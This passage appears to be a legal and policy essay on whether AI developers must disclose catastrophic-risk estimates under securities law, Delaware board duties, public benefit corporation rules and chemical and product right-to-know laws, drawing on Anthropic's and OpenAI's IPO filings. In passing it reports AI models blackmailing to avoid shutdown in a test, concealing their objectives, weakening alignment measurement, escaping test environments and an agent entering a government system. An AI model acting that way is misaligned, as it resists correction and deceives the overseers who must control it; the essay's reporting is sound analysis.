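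Her position is different if she thinks there is a 70% chance that the safeguards will hold. She arguably does believe they are adequate, although she has doubts. But investors would assume that the company had tested the safeguards and that the results supported her belief. If the safeguards had failed their latest test, or the head of safety had objected in writing, the sentence could mislead investors even though she meant it. An objection from one junior engineer probably wouldn't matter if several senior colleagues had considered and overruled it. The Court gave almost the same example, with lawyers in place of engineers.

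She can avoid all of this by deleting the sentence. The company would still have to describe the risk that its safeguards fail, but *Omnicare* wouldn't require her to disclose that she puts that risk at 30%.

Proving what an executive believed is as hard here as it was with the tobacco executives. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. A plaintiff's lawyer would want to interview him, but his remark is too general to use as evidence. He named no executive and no particular statement, and he was describing what people tell reporters rather than the documents they sign.

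### Warning that something might happen when it already has

In March 2018, Google staff found that a software flaw had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, for about three years. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators' attention. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said there had been no material changes to its risk factors, which described such failures as something that could happen. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and investors sued. In 2021, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit let their main claims proceed because a warning that something might happen can mislead people when it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

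The same court reached a similar result against Facebook in 2023. The company had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard arguments in November 2024 and then dismissed the case without deciding it. Another federal appeals court was more lenient in 2015, reasoning that a warning about the future is not a statement about the present. But the Ninth Circuit covers California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, so their lawyers have to plan for its stricter rule.

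This rule is probably the most useful part of securities law for getting companies to publish evidence of risk. If a company's agents have already broken out of a test environment, the company can't safely tell investors only that a breakout might happen.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, and it published the document on October 26. In the meantime, Semafor tried drafting a risk factor for the possibility that "we might cause the end of civilization" in *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The filing's actual risk section takes up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

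ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the filing's main sentence on existential risk. In it, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run them with appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. Anthropic adds that the danger is greatest if people misuse, copy or weaponize the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy.

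Anthropic reports in this sentence that some people are worried, but it doesn't tell investors how many of its people are, how senior they are, or whether the company agrees with them. Like the 2023 extinction statement, the sentence is compatible with a high estimate of the risk or a very low one. No passage that news organizations have quoted from the prospectus gives a probability. Nolan mentions Amodei's estimate in her article on the filing, but it comes from his public remarks.

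An investor might call the sentence a half-truth, arguing that "within our organization" suggests a few anxious employees, when Amodei and Hubinger had both given double-digit estimates. Hubinger had also written that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," according to The State of AI. The argument would probably fail, because all these statements were already public and so part of the total mix of information. It would be much stronger against a company whose leaders had made such estimates only in private.

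Anthropic is more specific about its technology. Nolan reports that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company told investors its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." The models also write a growing share of the company's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate," according to CBS News.

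As Mowshowitz reads the filing, getting AI to improve AI is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company says that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this and that it won't slow down on its own. Investors therefore learn that the company expects to profit from the same activity that makes its models harder to check. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, made a similar point to CBS News. He said Anthropic wants investors' money to compete in building more autonomous systems, yet admits that its safety work might not keep up.

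In keeping with Item 105, Anthropic presents most of these dangers as dangers to its business. It lists "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" as the results if its models advance too quickly for it to safeguard them, according to an Associated Press report in Mint. It also warns that an accident at another company could hurt Anthropic by setting off a public backlash and new regulation. That is a real financial risk, because much of Anthropic's spending is fixed. By the end of September, it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If an accident stopped customers from using the models for long enough, the company could be unable to pay, even if nobody died.

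Anthropic also doubts that insurers have the expertise to price a catastrophe, since they have never written policies for such risks.

The company seems to have learned from the Alphabet and Facebook cases. It writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented," and that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons, ABC News reports. As an example of misuse, it describes how Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its coding tool against roughly 30 targets in September 2025 and broke into a few, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also cites recent cybersecurity incidents to show that autonomous models can produce unintended results, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

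CBS News quotes a warning that models could resist shutdown and resort to blackmail to stay in operation. A Claude model had already resorted to blackmail in a fictional test scenario, and Anthropic had published that result in May 2025. If Anthropic had hidden it, the word "could" in the warning would be a problem under the Alphabet ruling.

The company told investors that it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will judge correctly, NDTV Profit reports. This wording doesn't promise that the company's safeguards work, so little of it falls under *Omnicare*. It is also more honest than a statement of confidence would have been, whatever the lawyers' reasons for choosing it.

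### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, went public in June. The risk factors in its filing took up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Mint. The company told investors that its plans for data centers in orbit relied on unproven technology and might never be commercially viable. In January its chief executive, Elon Musk, had called the idea "a no-brainer," according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*.

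SpaceX also disclosed investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's chatbot, Grok. It warned that the investigations could cause it to lose access to some markets, "which has occurred in the past," as quoted in CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*. Its lawyers evidently had the same court rulings in mind.

Companies usually sound more worried in a prospectus than in public, because chief executives are selling a vision and lawyers are guarding against lawsuits. SpaceX fits that pattern on data centers. Anthropic does the opposite on extinction, as Amodei and Hubinger have publicly given probabilities while the prospectus refers only to concerns. An investor who read only the prospectus would have learned a lot about Anthropic's problems with its models but not how likely its leaders think a catastrophe is.

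OpenAI has also filed a confidential draft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, so the public can't yet see its risk factors. It now hopes to list in 2027, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. It must publish the registration statement at least 15 days before it formally markets the shares. Its lawyers will have to decide what the statement says about the Hugging Face attack, the Australian break-in and the models whose release it has delayed. Describing any of these as a mere possibility would expose the company to a lawsuit.

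### Has anyone sued?

Anthropic's shares, offered at $83, began trading on November 19 and closed that day at $97.17, according to Kiến Thức's Vietnamese report *Anthropic lập kỷ lục IPO*. The following week they fell to just under $74, then rose to a record, according to cash.ch's *Anthropic auf Rekordhoch*. By December 3 they were 45% above the offering price. Press coverage through that date reports no securities suit over the listing.

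This is partly because Section 11 lets investors recover only losses below the offering price. If that price was $83, someone who bought at $83 and sold at $74 could claim up to $9 a share. Someone who paid $97 and sold at $74 could also claim no more than $9, despite losing $23. Anyone who kept the shares has nothing to claim while the price stays above $83.

Anthropic's shares hit their low in the same week that Axios reported employees' fears about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. An investor who sold then could argue that the report revealed something the prospectus had left out. Anthropic would answer that it had mentioned concern among its staff. It could also avoid paying by proving that the price fell for another reason, such as general nervousness about AI shares, which the Wall Street Journal was reporting at the time. The investor would have a stronger case if she showed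 that senior managers knew how widespread the fear was and that it concerned particular models the company was counting on for revenue.

### Are risk factors just boilerplate?

Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he thinks some parts still matter. Companies include risk factors partly to protect themselves, and listing an outcome doesn't mean that anyone expects it, as Reuters noted of SpaceX's filing. A warning also doesn't oblige a company to make anything safer, so Anthropic can tell investors that AI might be an existential risk and keep building it as before. Investors evidently weren't put off, since they bought $81 billion of shares in the largest IPO ever.

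The State of AI takes the opposing view in its commentary, arguing that for years Anthropic could discuss existential risk with unusually little downside, and that doing so even helped it stand out from competitors. A registration statement is different because officers and directors sign it and can be sued over it.

That reply is right about the liability, but investors sue companies for warning too little and almost never for warning too much. A careful lawyer would therefore include a sentence about existential risk even if nobody in management believed in it, so the sentence is poor evidence of what Anthropic's leaders think. Specific admissions, such as the statement that models are learning to conceal their objectives, are better evidence. That statement would not come from a standard form, and a company has no obvious reason to tell buyers this unless it is true and leaving it out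 would be dangerous.

Those admissions also limit what Anthropic can say later. If an executive assured investors that the company could reliably tell whether its models were aligned, the investors' lawyers would compare that with what the prospectus said about measurement. And if Anthropic's ability to measure alignment does get materially worse, the company can't safely keep telling shareholders that this ability "may decline."

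## Duties of boards and officers under Delaware law

Even if executives can lawfully leave their estimates of catastrophic risk out of a prospectus, they may still have to share them with the company's directors. The duties of directors and officers depend on the law of the state where the company is incorporated. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, although their headquarters are in San Francisco. SpaceX reincorporated in Texas in 2024, so Delaware law doesn't govern Musk's duties to its board.

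### Reporting systems and red flags

Directors meet a few times a year and depend on staff for most of what they know. The oversight duty requires them to set up systems that report serious risks to them, and to pay attention to those reports. The duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors to refer patients. Shareholders had brought a derivative suit, in which they sued the directors on the company's behalf and any damages would go to the company. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure that information reaches them. He also called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

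The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty of oversight in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), after a bank paid $50 million because its staff had failed to report suspicious transactions. Under that ruling, directors are liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they consciously ignored warnings ("red flags") from the system they had. In both cases they must have acted in bad faith, meaning they knew they weren't doing their job. The bank's directors won because the bank had a reasonable reporting system, even though that system failed. Bad faith is hard to prove. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith.

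Shareholders had more success in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, managers had seen test results showing contamination, but the board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report such results. Blue Bell replied that inspectors visited its plants and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead, reasoning that the board had to try to monitor food safety because it was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

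Two years later, shareholders used this ruling against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes. The complaint alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, that employees' safety complaints had no route to the board, and that after the first crash the directors treated the matter mainly as a public relations problem. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn refused to dismiss the claims. A leading director had told reporters about safety measures the board hadn't taken, and Zurn took this as evidence of bad faith because it suggested that the directors knew what they should have been doing. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, so the allegations never went to trial.

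Model safety is as central to an AI company as controlling listeria is to an ice cream maker. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published in The Standard. Blue Bell and Boeing had no such committee. Anthropic's committee would protect its directors from the claim that they had no system for overseeing safety, provided that it meets and that staff report their findings to it.

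### What officers must tell the board

A reporting system can't work properly if executives keep the worst news to themselves. In January 2023, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. The law firm Goodwin (2023) describes this as the first Delaware decision to say so expressly.

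The defendant was McDonald's head of human resources. Shareholders alleged that his department ignored complaints of sexual harassment, that employees feared retaliation for complaining, and that he harassed employees himself. Workers had filed coordinated complaints with a federal agency and walked out in 30 cities, but he allegedly didn't report the problem to the directors.

Under the ruling, officers must try in good faith to set up information systems, watch for red flags in their own areas, and either deal with what they find or report it upward. Red flags include information the board would want. As agents of the company, officers must also disclose facts they should know may affect its decisions. Like directors, they are liable only for bad faith. Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors that March because the shareholders hadn't shown grounds to infer that the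 directors responded to the warnings in bad faith, according to JD Supra.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company thinks there is a 20% chance that its next model will cause a catastrophe, but tells the directors that the risk is well under control. A chief executive is responsible for the whole company, including safety. If he also hid failed tests, the shareholders would have a strong case. If the directors had seen every test result and he hid only his own estimate, the case would be less certain, because the red flags in the decided cases were facts about misconduct or danger, not opinions. But directors rely on a chief executive's judgment as well as his data, and he could hardly deny knowing that his estimate might affect their vote on releasing the model. A court could reasonably find that he breached his duty, though no reported Delaware decision has dealt with a concealed estimate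 like this.

An executive who tells the directors everything he believes about catastrophic risk, but doesn't tell the public, has done what the oversight duty requires. The duty exists so that the board can run the company, and it gives outsiders no right to the same information. The directors must respond to the warning in good faith, but they don't have to publish it.

Shareholders can sometimes find out later what a chief executive believed, because Delaware lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose. The shareholders in *Marchand* used minutes to show that Blue Bell's board hadn't discussed food safety. In March 2025 the state limited inspections mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. Shareholders might therefore obtain a risk estimate that the chief executive gave the board in writing, but probably not one he shared in a private message, unless a lawsuit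 got far enough for the plaintiffs to demand it.

### What the board must tell shareholders

The main case on honesty toward shareholders is *Malone v. Brincat* (1998). Investors in Mercury Finance, a lender, alleged that its directors had overstated its earnings for years, and that the company lost almost all its value, about $2 billion. The directors argued that Delaware's disclosure rules didn't apply because they hadn't been asking shareholders to vote on anything. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly give shareholders false information breach their duty even when they aren't seeking a vote, and can be liable if this harms the company or its shareholders.

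When directors ask shareholders to vote, for example on a merger, they must disclose all the material facts they have about the matter. At other times they have no general duty under Delaware law to volunteer information. The directors of an AI company could therefore stay silent then about the chance of catastrophe, but they couldn't tell shareholders it was negligible while believing it was 20%.

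### Public benefit corporations

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider the interests of people other than shareholders only to the extent that doing so benefits the shareholders. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives Twitter as an example in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. He says Elon Musk offered so much for the company that its directors would have breached their duties by turning him down, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to own a public forum.

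A public benefit corporation has more freedom. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, it must name a public benefit in its charter, and its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity," according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

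Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, which would include everyone if its model could kill everyone. But being affected doesn't entitle someone to enforce this requirement. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. Anthropic has acknowledged that this type of company doesn't make directors directly accountable to anyone but shareholders, and gave this as a reason for creating its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

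Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and section 367 requires them to own at least 2% of the company between them or, if its shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,000 shares, which a group of worried employees or small investors could put together. OpenAI hasn't listed its shares, so its shareholders would need the full 2%, worth about $17 billion at the $852 billion valuation in CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. An outsider who buys shares in a listed company can generally bring a derivative suit only over decisions the directors make after the purchase.

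Section 366 also requires a public benefit corporation to give its shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must contain the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about how well the company did by those standards, and an overall assessment.

A public benefit corporation's benefit statement could be a good place to disclose evidence of risk, because it covers the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. However, the board chooses the objectives and standards it reports against. A board that measured only how many researchers worked on safety could report steady progress while the company's models became more dangerous. The statement also goes to shareholders, and the company doesn't have to publish it unless its charter or bylaws require it.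 Anthropic publishes a benefit report, but Chakravorti says that its disclosures describe effort rather than results.

### A board that accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe

Courts usually protect informed, honest business decisions even when they turn out badly. In 2009 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors, whom shareholders accused of ignoring signs that the market for risky mortgages would collapse. The court reasoned that the oversight duty doesn't make directors liable for misjudging business risk. But courts don't protect decisions to break the law. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, the same court wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Directors can't decide to violate safety rules because the fines would be cheaper than compliance.

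The board of an AI company worth $1 trillion might hear from its chief executive and several outside experts that its next model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. After questioning them for two days, the directors might vote to release the model because the company would be worth $4 trillion if all went well. Even if the shares would be worthless after a catastrophe, the company's expected value would be 0.9 × $4 trillion = $3.6 trillion. This calculation ignores the shareholders' lives and their other investments.

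The oversight duty probably wouldn't help anyone who sued these directors, because their reporting system worked and they paid attention to the warning. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the release was illegal. Some states make it a crime to recklessly endanger other people's lives, and a 10% chance of mass death seems a clear enough danger. If a court accepted that argument, the directors would be in the same position as the directors of a mining company that knowingly broke safety rules. But they would answer that recklessness means taking an unjustified risk, and that the benefits justified this one. No law yet settles the question by setting an acceptable probability of catastrophe for the release of an AI model.

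If the company were a public benefit corporation, the directors would also have to weigh the lives of outsiders. Under Section 365(b), their decision would still be proper if it was informed and disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." Häggström's taxi passengers would all refuse a 1% chance of death to save five minutes. The AI directors could promise much larger benefits, such as cures for diseases, and could argue that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same thing. They could also point out that Musk and Amodei have put the risk at 10% or more and kept building. Even a judge who found the decision appalling might therefore hesitate to rule that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

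The plaintiff might argue that the directors had a conflict of interest because they owned shares, but under section 365(c) share ownership alone doesn't create one. Under the same section, if there is no conflict, failing to balance the interests properly isn't bad faith unless the charter provides otherwise. If the charter protects directors from damages for carelessness, they would probably pay nothing, though a court could still order the company to stop.

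If the chief executive had instead told the board that the risk was 1% when he believed it was 10%, the board's decision would be much harder to call informed, and he might be liable for misleading the directors. So the law gives executives a reason to be honest with the board, but leaves a board that has heard the truth considerable freedom to go ahead.

### Anthropic's trust

Investors choose only some of the directors who balance Anthropic's public benefit against stockholders' financial interests. The five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust also elect directors, through a special share that pays them nothing. Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI.

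The Associated Press report describes limits on the trust's power. The trust elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders elect another three. The company's founders have 50.1% of the votes for those three. The trust nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are likely to control to appoint or remove that person. The Standard reports that one member is Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister.

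Anthropic's trustees couldn't fire Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, even if they came to believe he was hiding how dangerous a model was. They could replace the three directors they elect, but they would need a fourth vote to control the board. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before Anthropic listed its shares, that a supermajority of the company's investors could terminate the trust.

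The trust makes it more useful to tell the board the truth. At least three directors were chosen by trustees with no financial interest in releasing a model, so they are freer than most directors to object. But the trustees depend on the company for information, and they can't act on an estimate they haven't been given. They also have no obvious duty to tell the public what they learn.

Ordinary investors have even less power. Anthropic's prospectus warned that the company's structure could make it hard for them to replace directors, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The prospectus also warned that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, NDTV Profit reports. Investors who bought shares after reading this would find it hard to complain that Anthropic had held back a dangerous model, but they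 could still complain if the company hadn't told the board why the model was dangerous.

### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf, so OpenAI needed those of Delaware and California not to oppose the change. It made several commitments to them:

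- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model. Its chair doesn't sit on the company's board but can attend the board's meetings and receive its papers.
- The attorneys general get advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI is governed.

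As written, the second commitment is much stricter than Delaware's balancing rule. The directors in the example above voted for a 10% risk because of the money. OpenAI's directors couldn't give that reason, but they could still say that releasing the model served the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The promise about the committee's chair bears more directly on disclosure, because anything the chief executive tells the company's board also reaches someone who can stop a release, though this doesn't help if he tells the board nothing.

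The attorneys general, unlike ordinary citizens, could act if OpenAI broke its promises. They could also agree to weaken those promises. One critic told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask for changes.

Musk tried to undo the restructuring in court. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued it, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury in Oakland took about 90 minutes to find that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had acted lawfully, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.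 Musk said he would appeal.

The case shows how private beliefs can become public. The evidence included hundreds of pages of emails, texts and meeting notes, along with Brockman's personal diaries.

### Proposals for telling outsiders

Leo Strine, who wrote the *Marchand* opinion as Delaware's chief justice, argued in his lecture *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test* (2025) that directors should have a binding duty to workers, consumers and society. He praised AI companies for becoming public benefit corporations, but noted that shareholders still hold most of the power to choose directors. He therefore wanted board committees that monitor how a company affects outsiders, and reporting systems that give those committees information about product safety.

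Strine also argued that large private companies should have to disclose as much about their effects on society as listed companies do. This makes sense for AI, since being private doesn't make OpenAI's models any safer.

His most demanding claim is that corporate leaders whose companies cause harm shouldn't be able to use ignorance as a defense. If a developer said it couldn't control or didn't understand what it built, he would treat that as an admission of liability. This goes well beyond current Delaware law, under which directors who honestly fail to understand a danger aren't acting in bad faith. Leaders would gain much less from not asking about risks, but the rule might also discourage people who understand AI from joining boards.

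Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, describing how its products could harm others. This needs no new theory of liability. He argues that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation already commits it to consider those people. To show what the prospectus leaves out, he uses a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. The register records who was harmed and whether remedies exist, and its entries include people whom a Dutch fraud algorithm wrongly flagged. He also wants the company to report who checks its AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it.

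As he describes it, the statement would mostly cover harms that have already happened. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, so the statement would need a section on dangers that have appeared only in tests. Anthropic could add one without waiting for a legislature, since Delaware law lets a company's charter or bylaws require it to publish its benefit statement, publish it more often than every two years, and have an outside body certify its progress. The company could also include its leaders' estimates of the chance of catastrophe and say how much they disagree, though Delaware law doesn't require this.

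## Right-to-know laws for hazardous substances and products

Delaware law lets AI companies publish more about the dangers of their products but doesn't require it. American law often requires companies that handle dangerous chemicals or sell consumer products to tell workers, neighbors, customers or regulators about a hazard before anyone gets hurt. Legislators wrote these laws without AI in mind, but they had to decide what companies must disclose, to whom, and how anyone could check whether it was true.

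### Who must tell whom

| Law | Who must tell whom | What triggers the duty | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory (1986) | Industrial plants tell EPA and their state, and EPA publishes the figures | Handling more than a set weight of a listed chemical in a year | By July 1 for the previous calendar year |
| Hazard Communication Standard (1983) | Chemical makers tell the businesses they supply, and employers tell workers | Scientific evidence that a chemical is hazardous | With the first shipment, and within three months of significant new information |
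| Proposition 65 (California, 1986) | Businesses tell the people they expose | Exposing people to more than a safe level of a listed chemical | Before the exposure |
| Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), section 8(e) (1976) | Companies that make, process or distribute chemicals tell EPA | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that there is a substantial risk | "Immediately," which EPA generally reads as 30 days |
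| Consumer Product Safety Act (CPSA), section 15(b) (1972) | Makers, importers, distributors and retailers tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product is dangerous | Within 24 hours |

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) describes it as a last-minute addition to a law on emergency planning that neither EPA nor most environmental groups cared much about. The inventory covers plants with at least ten full-time employees that make or process more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical a year, or use more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. Most of the releases these plants report are deliberate and legal, so reporting a release doesn't amount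 to admitting a violation.

Under the Hazard Communication Standard, a chemical's maker must study the available evidence, label the chemical, and write a safety data sheet about its dangers. Employers must train their workers and let them read the sheets. The maker can withhold the chemical's identity as a trade secret, but must still disclose its health effects, and must give the identity to a doctor who needs it in an emergency. An AI law could similarly let companies keep their methods secret but not the dangers. However, the standard doesn't require makers to test their chemicals, and an AI law with the same gap would let a company avoid disclosing dangers by not testing for them.

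According to the Center for Progressive Reform, California's Proposition 65 requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. The list contains about 900 chemicals. A business doesn't have to warn about a carcinogen if lifelong exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people. An executive who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% believes the risk of death is 10,000 times that threshold. However, scientists usually calculate the cancer risk from studies of animals or workers, while the executive's estimate is a personal judgment.

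### When information "reasonably supports" a conclusion

To report to the Toxics Release Inventory, a plant manager mostly needs to check a list of chemicals and measure quantities. TSCA section 8(e) and CPSA section 15(b) have no such list, so someone at the company has to judge whether the evidence points to danger. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2008) complained that the CPSA has no objective standard for when a defect or risk becomes serious enough to report.

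Neither law makes disclosure depend on what an executive personally believes. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's regulations (2019), a company must report information from which a reasonable person could conclude that its product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A chief executive must report tests that would convince a reasonable person that a treadmill is unsafe, even if she sincerely believes it is safe, but she doesn't have to report a bad feeling that no information supports. A company can also deny in the report that its product is dangerous, which lets the commission see the evidence even if the company disagrees about what it means.

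Under the regulations, companies should not "await complete or accurate risk estimates" before reporting, and they don't have to wait for an injury. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's staff guidance, *Duty to Report to CPSC*, advises, "when in doubt, report." Information should normally reach the chief executive or another responsible official within five working days, and a company that isn't sure whether to report has up to ten working days to investigate. The chief executive signs written reports or formally delegates the job.

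Executives have been sentenced to prison for failing to report a dangerous product. Charley Loh and Simon Chu ran a California company that imported dehumidifiers, and they learned in 2012 that the machines could overheat and catch fire. In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted both men of failing to report the danger, in the first criminal prosecution of individuals under the Consumer Product Safety Act. In June 2025 a judge sentenced each of them to more than three years. The duty to report made them criminally liable even though the jury acquitted them of wire fraud.

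The chemical law has produced larger disputes over what counts as reportable. EPA accused DuPont of withholding a 1981 blood test that showed PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. DuPont settled in 2005 for $16.5 million without admitting liability. Elementis faced a penalty of $2,571,800 for not submitting an epidemiological study, but an EPA appeals board reversed it in March 2015, largely because the study confirmed a danger the agency already knew about (Bell, 2015, *Environmental Appeals Board Issues Major Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) 8(e) Decision*). Companies evidently often misjudge what they must report, or withhold studies in the hope that nobody will check. When EPA offered in 1991 to cap penalties for companies that searched their own files, companies submitted more than 10,000 studies.

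The Medicare break-in shows how a similar rule might work for AI. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, 2026, and emailed the Australian agency on September 10. The product safety timetable would have given OpenAI until September 3 at the latest, allowing five days to pass the news up, ten to investigate and one to report. Even that delay would have been hard to justify, because the team already knew that an agent had entered a government system.

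The public may not find out about hazards that companies report under the product safety law. The commission generally has to keep these reports confidential unless it files a complaint, reaches a settlement, makes a formal finding of danger or gets the company's consent. Parents could buy Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play infant sleeper until April 2019, when Consumer Reports linked it to at least 32 deaths, partly using data the commission had sent it by mistake. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers within days.

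### Did publishing toxic releases reduce pollution?

The first figures from the Toxics Release Inventory surprised almost everyone. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman had estimated that companies released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry representatives called his estimate paranoid. The companies themselves then reported 2.7 billion pounds. Some managers had never seen a total for all their plants. The figures helped build support for the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990.

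Investors also reacted when EPA released the data in June 1989. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day, compared with how their shares would normally have moved. Hamilton also found that journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the companies whose shares fell most then cut their reported releases more than their competitors did.

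Total reported releases of the original chemicals fell by 46% between 1988 and 1999. According to *Environmental Information Disclosure* (Beierle, 2003), EPA called the program one of its most effective ever. But companies could report estimates instead of measurements, and much of the decline may have come from changes in how they calculated and reported releases. Graham and Miller cite a study of waste reported between 1991 and 1994 that attributed half of the reductions to "paper changes," such as renaming an activity.

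The reporting thresholds could also exaggerate declines in releases. If a plant used 10,100 pounds of a chemical one year and 9,900 the next, its reported releases could fall to zero even though it used only 2% less. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts came from plants that no longer had to report.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared plants' reports with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that large reported drops in emissions didn't always match the readings. It also tested the reports against Benford's law, under which the first digit in many natural sets of numbers is 1 about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%. The figures for lead and nitric acid didn't fit, which suggests that plants were reporting inaccurate numbers. A later test found no sign of widespread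 error in the inventory as a whole. Mistakes can also make a plant look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter looked into alarming emissions listed for Portland on EPA's public website and found that they weren't real.

Even the real reductions had several causes. Three paper mills accounted for 40% of the fall in discharges to rivers and lakes. One had closed, another had cut production because demand was weak, and the third had installed pollution controls under a legal agreement with EPA. The California Law Review article *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* argues more generally that disclosure changes companies' behavior mainly through legal consequences rather than persuasion or market pressure. The share prices and the later cuts suggest that publicity had some effect, but the 46% figure overstates it.

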